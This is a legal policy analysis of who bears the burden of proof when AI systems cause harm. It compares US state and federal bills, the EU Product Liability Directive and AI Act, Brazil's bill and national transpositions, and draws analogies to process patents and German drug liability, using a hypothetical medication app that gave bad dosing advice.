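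A less conspicuous clause could matter more. If a system violates an applicable safety statute or regulation, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce. The court may also consider compliance, but compliance does not rule out a defect. If a regulation required dosing apps to refer questions about missed tablets to a pharmacist, the patient could prove a defect with a screenshot showing that her app had not done so. The clause would have little effect until legislatures passed more AI safety rules. Developers would also dispute whether a law that only requires them to publish a safety plan counts as a safety statute.

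Unlike the Future of Life Institute's product bill, the AI LEAD Act contains no duty to keep test records or logs. It protects a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but it does not specify who must prove the modification. If the model developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company that deployed the system may be liable in its place, whereas the institute's bill relies on shared liability in that situation.

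Durbin's bill cites the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots as one reason for the law, and the certainty that one federal framework would give developers as another. It might not provide that certainty, because it would let states enact stronger protections, and developers could still face different rules across the country. Developers could also object that the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened years earlier.

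### Vermont's presumption for careful developers

Vermont's bill shares some language with the AI LEAD Act but protects developers more. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026), a developer is liable only if the claimant proves a failure of reasonable care, and the bill provides no inference from circumstantial evidence. A developer also gets a rebuttable presumption that its product is not defective if it tests and audits the system in line with industry best practices, mitigates foreseeable risks "to the extent possible", discloses those risks, and keeps a data sheet for the state's attorney general. Extra conditions apply to products likely to be used by children.

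This presumption would not move the burden of persuasion, because the claimant already has to prove the defect. Its main effect would probably be on the jury, which would hear that the law starts by assuming the product was sound. A judge might also demand more evidence from the claimant before letting the case continue, though the bill does not set a higher standard.

The conditions for the presumption could help the patient. The data sheet must describe the training datasets, the foreseeable risks, and the results of red-teaming, which is testing by people who try to make the system misbehave. The developer must also include this information prominently in its terms and conditions. A developer that wanted the presumption would have to publish much of what a claimant would otherwise have to seek in discovery, and the bill includes no exception for trade secrets. Many developers might decide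 that a modest advantage in court was not worth disclosing so much.

Claimants could also avoid the presumption, which applies to lawsuits under the new law. The bill leaves existing product liability and common-law claims in place, so a patient with a good claim of either kind could bring that instead.

The text also has a drafting problem. To prove a design defect, the claimant must show that the developer "accounted for both intended uses and reasonably foreseeable unintended uses". Read literally, this requires her to prove that the developer was careful, which is presumably the opposite of what was intended.

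Companies that deploy AI can qualify for the same presumption much more easily. They need a risk management policy that is reasonable for their size, consistent with industry best practices, and available for employees and the attorney general to read. The bill does not require them to test anything. The company behind the medication app could qualify with a well-written policy, even if nobody there had ever tested the app with a question about a missed dose.

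### Illinois: immunity for publishing a safety plan

Illinois SB 3444, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would go much further to protect developers. The bill, which OpenAI supported, would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

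A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also have resulted either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person had done it. Poor dosing advice would normally meet neither condition, so the patient could sue as before.

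SB 3444 covers much the same disasters as the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, but it would limit developers' liability instead of expanding it. If a model helped a terrorist kill 100 people with a biological weapon, the institute's bill would make the developer pay even if it had been careful, whereas under SB 3444 even a careless developer would pay nothing, provided it had published the required documents and had not been reckless.

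The conditions are light. The protocol needs to contain only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing procedures, risk thresholds and security, and the developer may redact trade secrets from both documents. The developer must have followed the protocol before release, but the shield does not depend on what it did afterwards, even though the protocol must describe how it will monitor its deployments. It need not publish new documents for a model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. It can also qualify by committing to the EU's safety and security requirements or by entering an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models, so long as it has produced a similar protocol.

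The shield would change what victims must look for in discovery. An overlooked test report may show negligence, but proving recklessness generally takes internal messages and warnings which show that the company knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. The bill does not specify who has the burden of proof on recklessness. Courts usually expect a defendant claiming immunity to prove that it meets the conditions, and under that approach the developer would have to show that it had not been reckless. But a court could also read the bill as requiring the claimant to prove recklessness.

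The best argument for SB 3444 is that it gives developers a reason to publish safety plans and open their models to outside testing before anything goes wrong. A negligence lawsuit after a mass killing might not do this, and might bankrupt the company before most victims had received compensation. But a state can require safety plans without limiting lawsuits. Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which Fortune (2026) described as requiring a public safety and child protection plan and reports of catastrophic risks. SB 3261 would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

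Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reported that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is weak evidence about this bill because the question, as Wisor described it, concerned a general exemption, not a conditional one for rare disasters.

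By April 2026, SB 3444 had not advanced beyond committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists its last action as a referral to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on 18 February, and PPC Land (2026) reported a committee deadline of 24 April. In May the legislature passed SB 315, a separate bill that requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

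### How California's shield disappeared

In its original form, California's SB 813 would have created a safe harbour for AI models and applications certified by private organisations that the attorney general had approved. If a certified system injured someone, then except in cases of intentional misconduct, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves everything else. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a staff analysis, called this "near total immunity".

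Supporters wanted to reward companies for submitting to outside checks early. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argued that the system would make liability more predictable for developers. Academics and civil society experts wrote to the committee that traditional agencies struggle to regulate such a fast-changing technology, and that independent experts could update the standards faster.

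The committee's analysis gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Certification would give companies a reason not to look for problems, since ignorance would help them show that they had not acted intentionally. Certifiers would also compete for customers, which could lower their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

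Consumer Attorneys of California made what is probably the strongest objection. Courts can already consider compliance with good safety standards when deciding whether a company was careful. A defence based on a certificate matters most when the certifier's standards were bad, because a company that met good ones would often win anyway. Business groups also opposed the bill, with the California Chamber of Commerce complaining that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear.

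In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found to be contrary to it. This resembles the weaker kind of presumption in California's Evidence Code. Claimants in negligence cases must already produce evidence of carelessness, so the amendment removed most of the protection the bill offered developers.

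Even that version failed to get through the legislature in 2025. Fathom planned to return with a different type of legal protection, its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final text on 9 September 2026. It gives audited developers no presumption and no defence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability.

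Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) found the exact meaning of the audit clause unclear and suggested that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause is close to what Consumer Attorneys of California had described as existing law, but it may spare a developer from having to argue over whether the jury can hear about the audit. A claimant could also use the audit if it identified a problem that the developer ignored.

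The clause will have little practical effect for some time. Newsom ordered the state to publish its criteria for the new verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Those organisations must report on their methods each year, but may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions.

### Professional users, Brazil and the UK

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, also offers protection in exchange for disclosure. It would shield developers from civil claims over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish documentation about the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour. It would not protect reckless developers. Supporters argue that professionals are trained to check answers and already owe a duty to their clients. The patient in the medication case asked the app herself,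 so the shield would not apply. If her pharmacist had relied on the same answer, she might have a claim only against the pharmacist, who has less access to the evidence than the developer. Publication would help professionals judge when to trust a model, but general documentation would rarely explain a particular wrong answer.

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, comes closer to a true reversal. Under the version that the Senate approved in December 2024, a judge must reverse the burden in the victim's favour if the way the system works would make proof excessively difficult. This test targets the problem more directly than one based on the size of the disaster or the model. But the parties may have to argue about how difficult the proof would be before they know who has to provide it, and the victim may need some technical evidence for that argument too. In the UK, the Law Commission began a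 review of product liability in 2025, including how the law should treat software and AI. The Commission recommends reforms to Parliament, so its review does not itself change who must prove what.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Who proves what | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute product bill | Harm from a frontier model | Claimant proves defect and causation; developer proves that a third party's alteration caused the harm | Preponderance for the alteration; missing records allow an adverse inference | Model text, promoted in July 2026 |
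| Future of Life Institute strict liability bill | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model | Claimant proves causation and the scale of the harm, but no defect | Strict liability | Model text, promoted in July 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute position on the EU proposal | Harm from a narrow high-risk system | Provider disproves fault or causation, possibly only after a breach of safety rules | Reversed burden | Published in 2023; the EU proposal was later withdrawn |
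| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Harm from an AI system | Claimant proves the case, with a possible inference of defect | Preponderance; breach of a safety rule establishes a defect | Introduced in September 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| Vermont H.792 | Harm from a generative or high-impact system | Claimant proves defect; a developer that tests and discloses gets a presumption of no defect | Preponderance | Introduced in 2026 |
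| Illinois SB 3444 | Mass harm through weapons or autonomous criminal conduct | Developer is immune if it published its plans and was not reckless; burden not specified | Recklessness or intent | In committee as of April 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Any lawsuit over AI harm in which an approved audit took place | No change; the audit is relevant evidence | Ordinary civil standard | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
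| RISE Act | Errors when professionals use AI | Developer is immune if it published the required documentation | No protection for recklessness | Introduced in 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| Brazil PL 2338/2023 | Proof is excessively difficult for the victim | Judge reverses the burden | Reversed burden | Passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies |

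## How does EU product liability law shift the burden of proof?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, contains a milder version of Brazil's rule on excessively difficult proof. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court can order the defendant to hand over evidence, and in certain situations it must presume the defect, the causal link or both. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and may make them stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows it.

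Liability is strict, as it was under the 1985 directive that this one replaces. The main change for AI is that software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's phone or on a remote server. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

### Is the patient covered?

The new rules apply to products that a company places on the EU market, or puts into service, after 8 December 2026. The original text set the cut-off at 9 December, but the old directive covers only products from before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026, though law firms often still give it as 9 December.

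If the medication app had gone on sale in the spring of 2026, the old rules would therefore apply, even if the patient took the extra tablet in 2028. A substantial modification after the cut-off may bring an older product under the new rules, according to the law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a change is substantial only if the maker did not foresee it in the initial risk assessment and it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. Replacing the language model behind the app might qualify if the new model gave worse dosing advice. But the patient would need the risk assessment to show that the company had not foreseen the change, and the directive's disclosure rule helps her get it only if the directive applies.

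The directive covers her kind of injury. She could recover her hospital costs and lost income, and compensation for pain where national law allows it. Medically recognised damage to psychological health also counts, which would matter in cases like those over ChatGPT and mental distress. Only individuals can claim for their own losses, although an insurer that paid the hospital bill may be able to take over the patient's claim.

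The directive does not impose liability for financial loss on its own, invasion of privacy or discrimination, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment system would have no claim under it. The same is true of someone who followed a language model's bad career tip, an example from Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*.

It is less clear whether bad advice counts as a product defect at all. The EU directive's recitals, the opening explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, treat software as a product but not information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a bad tip did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

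The companies would compare their app's answer to the horseradish tip. The patient would reply that her complaint is about the software that composed the answer, and the recitals give her some support. According to them, software can cause damage "through its execution", and people can legitimately expect its designers to prevent hazardous behaviour. Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt*, a news report on Austria's draft law, takes the view that an incorrect chatbot answer is not enough for liability by itself and that the product must have a relevant safety defect. The patient has a good argument that advice to double a blood thinner meets that condition, but no court has yet had to decide.

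### Getting the evidence under Article 9

The patient must sue, then present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a word the directive does not define. The leaflet, her hospital records and the conversation on her phone would probably be enough. The court must then require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal".

She could ask for the log of her conversation, the standing instructions in force that night, the record of the model version, and any tests on missed doses. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* says a German court may order disclosure of material such as technical documentation, design records, testing materials and monitoring data. The company may also have to compile new documents from what it already holds, such as a list of earlier complaints about dosing answers. If the cost is proportionate,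 the court can require the material in an easily understandable form, so a disk of raw logs might not be enough.

Disclosure must stay within what is necessary and proportionate. A request for every complaint ever made about the model would probably fail, because the recitals warn against non-specific searches. A request for the weights would be harder to justify than one for test results, since a claimant can learn little from reading them. The court must consider the company's interest in its trade secrets and can limit who sees them, but the directive contains no blanket exemption for them. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to secrecy in a data protection case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

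The defendant can also request evidence if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence. The app company might request messages in which the patient told a friend she was going to double the dose anyway.

The directive requires disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal," and the app company probably doesn't have the model developer's internal evaluations. To get them, the patient would need to sue both companies. The directive lets her do this, because a developer whose defective component made the app defective is liable alongside the app company, and she can recover her whole loss from either.

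Deleted records are a bigger problem because the directive, unlike the Future of Life Institute's product bill, imposes no duty to keep records. The patient has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. If the app company routinely deleted conversations after 90 days, it could truthfully answer that it no longer had her log to disclose. She would then depend on national rules about lost evidence.

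### What a court must presume under Article 10

| Situation | What the claimant must show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose | That the defendant did not hand over relevant evidence it had to disclose | Defect |
| Breach of a safety rule | That the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| Obvious malfunction | That the malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
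| Typical damage | That the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Excessive difficulty | That proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and that the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

If the app company refused to produce its test results, the court would have to presume that the app was defective. This goes further than the Future of Life Institute's bill, which makes the inference optional. The presumption gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, although one with a damning report might still prefer it to disclosure. It covers only the defect, so the patient would still have to establish causation.

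The EU's closest equivalent to *res ipsa loquitur* is the presumption that a product is defective if it obviously malfunctioned. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The patient could argue that an app which contradicts the leaflet has also obviously malfunctioned. But the recitals describe cases where the defect is undisputed, and the companies would certainly dispute this one. Sweden's draft law appears to allow the presumption even when the defect is disputed, according to Jones Day.

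Bleeding is the typical result of too much blood thinner, so if the court finds that the app recommended unsafe doses, it should presume causation. This presumption applies once the claimant has "established" that the product is defective, but the directive does not specify whether it also applies when the court has only presumed the defect, for instance because the company withheld evidence. If it does, a company that refuses to disclose evidence could have to disprove both the defect and causation.

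The rule on excessive difficulty matters most for AI. The recitals list factors that can make a case complex, including the use of machine learning and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The patient would have to argue that proof was excessively difficult, but she would not have to prove that difficulty or explain what made the system hard to understand. This avoids much of the problem with Brazil's test. It also suits accidents like the one involving the street-cleaning robot, where even an expert might not find the cause.

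The patient must also show that a defect or causal link is "likely". How much this standard helps her depends on where she sues. A German judge normally has to be convinced to a degree that leaves no reasonable doubt, so "likely" is a much lower standard. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities. If "likely" means more likely than not, an Irish claimant gains almost nothing on this point.

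The standard of proof could also be read as lower, because the recitals require only that the defect be "a likely cause" of the damage. That could include a software fault with a 45 per cent chance of having caused an accident, if every other explanation is less probable. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide which reading is correct.

According to the recitals, the aim was to help claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Jones Day reports that Sweden nevertheless regards the presumptions as a reversal in practice, and the firm concludes that makers of complex products will have to prove them safe before a claimant has proved any defect. The firm's conclusion overstates the rule on excessive difficulty, because the claimant must first show that a defect is likely. It more accurately describes what happens to a company that refuses to disclose evidence.

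### What the companies can prove in reply

A defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, but the directive does not specify how strong the defendant's evidence must be. California's two kinds of presumption differ on this point. German procedural law generally requires the opponent of a statutory presumption to prove the opposite, as California's stronger kind does.

Suppose the court presumes that the app was defective, and the companies respond with their ten thousand correct answers. These show that dangerous answers are rare, but the EU test is whether the app was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A court could decide that people expect an app for prescriptions never to contradict the leaflet on a blood thinner. A disclaimer telling users to ask a pharmacist would not help the companies, since a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The patient could not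 prove a defect solely by showing that a later version of the app answers the question correctly.

The companies might do better on causation. If the log showed that she wrote "I've just taken two, is that all right?", the app's answer could not have caused the extra dose. She and the companies both have a copy of the conversation, so their access to the evidence on this point is unusually equal.

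Article 11 adds defences on which the company has the burden from the start. These are reversed burdens in the full sense, though each concerns a narrow question:

- *The defect appeared later.* A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the product was probably sound when it went on the market. This defence is not available if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A company that runs its app on its own servers could rarely use it, and the recitals make clear that a manufacturer remains liable for a product that it designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour.
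- *Nobody could have discovered the defect.* The company must prove that the most advanced accessible knowledge was not enough to discover it, up to the time the product left its control. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. Developers know that language models give wrong answers, so the defence would fail if the defect is that tendency. It has a better chance if the defect is some unknown flaw that produced this particular answer.
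- *The law required the defect.* This defence applies only if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, so it gives developers far less than the safe harbours in the US bills.
- *The other company caused it.* The model developer, as the maker of a component, can escape by proving that the app's design or the app company's instructions made the app defective. If the evidence on this point is unclear, the developer stays liable.

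The last of these defences gives the patient an advantage she would lack under *res ipsa loquitur*, where the two companies could each blame the other. Under the directive, any term in the app's conditions that limits liability to her also has no effect. But a court may reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault. The leaflet in the box is her best evidence that the answer was wrong, and the companies could argue that she should have read it.

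### How a breach of the AI Act becomes evidence

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, gives victims no right to compensation. A breach of the Act can still help them, because breaking mandatory safety rules is one of the grounds for presuming a defect. The patient would have to show which rule the company broke and that the rule was meant to prevent damage like hers. The Act's requirement that high-risk systems be suitably accurate would fit her case well. The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, but breaking that rule would not have made a double dose more likely.

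Missing paperwork is less certain to make a court presume that a product is defective. High-risk AI systems must have technical documentation and be able to log what they do, so that others can check them. According to the recitals of the EU's product liability law, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks the means to log its operation that EU or national law requires. The recitals contain no such statement about missing test reports or risk assessments. A company would argue that a missing document does not injure anyone, and a claimant would answer that the duty to document a risk exists to make the company deal with it.

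The documents are useful even if the company has done everything right, because the claimant can make a specific request for them under Article 9. Providers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documentation for ten years after placing a system on the market, which matches the directive's normal limit on claims. They must keep logs for only six months. If the patient took eight months to find a lawyer, the company could lawfully have deleted the record of her conversation, and she could not rely on the recital about logging because the app had the means to log.

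All of this depends on the app being high-risk. It might be if its purpose made it a medical device that needs outside certification, but an ordinary chatbot that answers a question about tablets probably would not be. The developer of the underlying model has its own duty to document it, mainly for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Courts would have to decide whether this duty is a product safety requirement.

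The trigger will also have little effect at first, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, a claimant would have to rely on other safety laws, such as the rules for medical devices. A regulator's finding would help her prove a breach, but a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect.

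### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the Commission's description of the directive as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in claims based on fault. It would have covered losses that product liability leaves out, including harm from discrimination, and both companies and individuals could have used it. The Future of Life Institute responded to this proposal in 2023.

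Its disclosure rule applied only to high-risk systems. Someone who suspected that such a system had harmed her could ask the provider or user for evidence and, if they refused, seek a court order before suing for damages. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.

The proposal also contained a presumption about causation. If a claimant showed a breach of a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court would presume that the breach caused the system's output. If the system was not high-risk, this applied only when the court thought that causation would be excessively difficult to prove.

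The patient would have gained little from it. Unless her app was high-risk, she would have had no right to disclosure and would have had to prove that the company was careless before any presumption helped her. She would also have had to prove that the app's answer led to her bleeding.

The European consumer organisation BEUC objected that victims would still have to prove fault in systems they could not understand. In a 2023 critique, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, similarly considered both proposals steps in the right direction but half-hearted, because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrowly defined presumptions. Industry groups argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough and a third law would add cost and uncertainty.

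In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Each country's own rules of proof therefore still govern negligence claims. The rejected job applicant may still have a remedy, because EU employment law shifts the burden of proof to the employer in discrimination cases once the claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination. The withdrawal most hurts claimants with purely financial losses, who can't use the product liability rules and have no EU right to the company's evidence.

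### Differences between national laws

Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October 2026. It contains the country's first general disclosure rule for product cases, since courts could previously order similar disclosure only in a few fields such as antitrust and patents, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

Industry and consumer groups disagreed over this part of the bill. The German chambers of commerce argued in DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the disclosure rules contradicted basic principles of civil procedure and that companies needed better protection for their secrets. At a parliamentary hearing in April, the federation of consumer organisations asked for a right to evidence before going to court. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, saw little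 need for this because he expected companies to hand over helpful evidence voluntarily to discourage hopeless lawsuits, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). His argument applies only to evidence that clears the company, since a company with incriminating files has an incentive to wait for a court order.

Germany's parliament made changes that favored both sides. A court can now appoint an independent expert to examine whether evidence needs to stay secret, and at first the opposing side's lawyers can see the material but their client cannot. Parliament also extended disclosure to third parties. In *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, the Social Democrats' parliamentary group claimed credit for including the authorities that monitor product safety. Wagner had doubted whether Germany had the power to require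 disclosure by third parties, but the directive's recitals list it among the matters left to national law. Parliament did not adopt proposals from the Bundesrat, which represents the states, to explicitly ban fishing expeditions and set stricter rules on how specific a request must be.

In Germany, the patient could therefore sue the app company alone and ask the court to order the model developer, as a third party, to disclose its evaluations. But a third party may refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect if it refuses. She would do better to sue the developer as well, because a defendant has no such right to refuse and faces the presumption if it fails to comply.

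Other countries have changed the presumptions themselves. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulty is enough, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the directive's ban on stricter or more lenient national rules, and manufacturers may challenge it. Sweden's draft requires disclosure before a claimant can rely on the difficulty of proof, while Finland treats an earlier request as helpful but optional. Finland's draft also gives companies no defence for undiscoverable defects, as the directive permits, while Sweden and Germany keep that defence. In the Netherlands, Jones Day found that the existing safeguards for confidential information do not apply automatically, so a defendant may have to ask for them.

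Most member states look likely to miss the deadline. About two months beforehand, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 states under way and 13, including France and Spain, showing no significant progress. Germany has since finished. Austria's bill was still out for consultation in early November.

A patient in a country that is late in adopting the directive into national law cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Her court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, but it cannot order disclosure or apply a presumption that the law excludes. She could in principle sue the state for failing to act in time, but she would have to prove that she lost her case because the rules were missing.

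## What happened when other areas of law reversed the burden in court?

The EU's presumptions for defective products are too new to have a track record, but courts have applied similar rules in other fields for more than a century. Patent owners, patients, job applicants and victims of data breaches have all had to prove facts that only the other side could see. A reversed burden has decided cases in some of these fields and barely come up in court in others.

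### Secret manufacturing processes

A patent can protect a way of making a chemical instead of the chemical itself. If a rival sells an identical chemical, the patent owner normally has to prove that the rival used the patented process, but the evidence is inside the rival's factory. Germany's patent law of 1891 made the rival prove that it had not used the process, according to *Process Patents* (2008), a reposted handbook chapter on TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

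Article 34 of the WTO agreement now requires all members to have such a rule in at least one of two situations. In one, the product is new, so competitors have had little time to invent another way of making it. In the other, there is a substantial likelihood that the rival used the patented process, and the patent owner has been unable to find out despite reasonable efforts. During the negotiations, the European Commission preferred the newness test and the US preferred the likelihood test. Developing countries unsuccessfully proposed leaving the burden on the patent owner in every case.

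A lot depends on the date a court uses to judge whether a product is new. If it uses the date of the patent application, the product stays new for the whole life of the patent, even if chemists have since found several other ways to make it. Argentina, settling a dispute with the US, proposed looking at the market at the time of the alleged infringement. The product would then normally no longer count as new if another supplier was already selling an identical, non-infringing product.

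The defendant only has to show that its process is different. German and Spanish courts have held that the patent owner must still prove that a slightly different process is close enough to infringe. Article 34 also requires courts to take account of the defendant's manufacturing and business secrets. *Process Patents* suggests the defendant could reveal its process to an independent expert who advises the court in confidence, or to one member of the patent owner's team who must keep it secret even from the rest of the team.

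In 2015, Finland's Supreme Court ruled on a dispute between Actavis and Novartis over the blood pressure drug valsartan. According to Kluwer Patent Blog (2015), the defendant must prove that it used a different process, but the reversed burden does not in itself require it to disclose its own. A manufacturer might prove this by showing, for example, that its product lacks a residue that the patented process always leaves. The ruling is milder than the handbook chapter's assumption that a defendant has to disclose its process to somebody.

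The US adopted the likelihood test in 1988, in section 295 of its patent statute. Once the patent owner meets the test, the other side bears "the burden of establishing that the product was not made by the process" (OpenJurist, *35 USC 295*), which is the burden of persuasion.

Congress expected patent owners to meet the test with circumstantial evidence. For example, trace impurities can show how someone made a chemical, or an expert can show that no other process would be economical. The committee reports show that Congress was thinking of foreign manufacturers beyond the reach of American discovery. If the factory is in the US, the patent owner can usually find out through discovery which process it used.

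Only 47 decisions cited section 295 in its first 32 years, up to August 2020, according to IPWatchdog's *Section 295's Potent but Overlooked Remedy in Process Patent Cases* (2020). Those that discuss it in detail show how much a patent owner has to do before the burden shifts. In *Aventis v. Barr*, the court refused to shift it because the owner's expert thought only that the supplier might have used the process. In *Syngenta v. Willowood*, the expert relied on laboratory tests, admissions and an analysis of which process made commercial sense, and the court found this sufficient even though the supplier's president denied using the process. Another court held that writing letters to the defendants was not a reasonable effort to find out which process was used, but was satisfied once the owner sent a witness to the supplier's factories.

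A count of citations is a poor measure of success because it leaves out defendants who disclosed their process or settled to avoid the presumption. Still, 47 decisions in 32 years is few, probably partly because the patent owner has to use discovery before the burden can shift, and discovery often shows what process the defendant used. *Process Patents* also predicted that the rule would matter less once every country granted patents on drugs themselves, since copying a drug is easier to prove than copying a process.

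The patient in the medication case would find the likelihood test harder to meet than a chemical company does. An expert can analyse the impurities in a chemical, but would have little to analyse in one wrong answer about a tablet.

### The same rule for AI training data

In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts apply a similar rule to AI. Suppose a developer trains a model on pirated novels, has that model write millions of pages, filters out anything that looks copied, and trains a new model on the rest. The new model has never processed the novels. A novelist who sues over it normally has to show that the developer had access to her book and that the output is substantially similar to it, but the output may not contain any similar passage.

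The proposed presumption would apply only after a court had ruled that training the original model infringed copyright and that no defence, such as fair use, excused it. The novelist would then have to make an initial showing that the newer model was "principally derived" from the older one. It would qualify if, for example, the developer had started from the older model's weights, trained the new model to imitate its answers, or used its output for a material share of the training data.

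The developer could then clear itself by a preponderance of the evidence. It could produce records showing that the model came from independent and lawful data, including lists of training datasets, licences, and a chart showing which saved versions of the model were built from which. Or it could show that it had removed the older model's influence, either by retraining from scratch on clean data or by "unlearning", a set of techniques meant to make a model forget particular data. An independent audit would have to confirm the result.

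To protect trade secrets, only the other side's outside lawyers and experts would see the records. If the records did not settle the question, the court could appoint a neutral expert to test the model under seal and report the conclusions without disclosing the weights.

An ordinary presumption in US federal courts shifts only the burden of production. Mukherjee and Chang cite section 295 as evidence that Congress thought this was too weak when the manufacturing process is hidden, and they ask judges to shift the burden of persuasion to developers as well.

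The comparison with patents works well in one respect, since a developer's records can show which data went into a model, much as a factory's records show which process it uses. But Congress enacted section 295, whereas Mukherjee and Chang want judges to shift the burden without legislation. The evidence that one model descends from another is also mostly in the developer's files, so the novelist may need discovery just to raise the presumption.

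Settlements could also keep the presumption from ever applying. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about pirated books, the judge issued a detailed ruling on fair use in 2025. The parties then proposed a $1.5 billion settlement, so the case is unlikely to produce the final judgment that later claimants would need. Even a final judgment would bind only the developer that lost and companies closely tied to it, so another company that had built on the infringing model could argue the question again.

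Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warned in 2017 that a strict rule of this kind in intellectual property law could penalise valuable products that do not infringe. Mukherjee and Chang reply that developers can always rebut the presumption and that courts can limit an order to the affected part of a model. Their reply assumes that developers have good records. A small company that built its product on a downloaded model years ago may be unable to prove where the model's training data came from, so it could lose even if the data was clean.

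### Drugs and pollution in Germany

After the thalidomide disaster, Germany made drug companies strictly liable for harm from their products. In 2002 it added a presumption of causation and a right to information, so that patients could obtain evidence and would have to meet a lower standard of proof.

The presumption that the drug caused the harm applies if the drug was capable of causing it in the particular case. Relevant factors include the dose, the timing, the pattern of injury and the patient's earlier health. The claimant in LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Endurteil v. 15.05.2025* (2025), a lawsuit over a Covid vaccine, relied on several of these factors. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that something else in the patient's circumstances was also capable of causing the harm, which is much easier than proving that the drug did not cause it.

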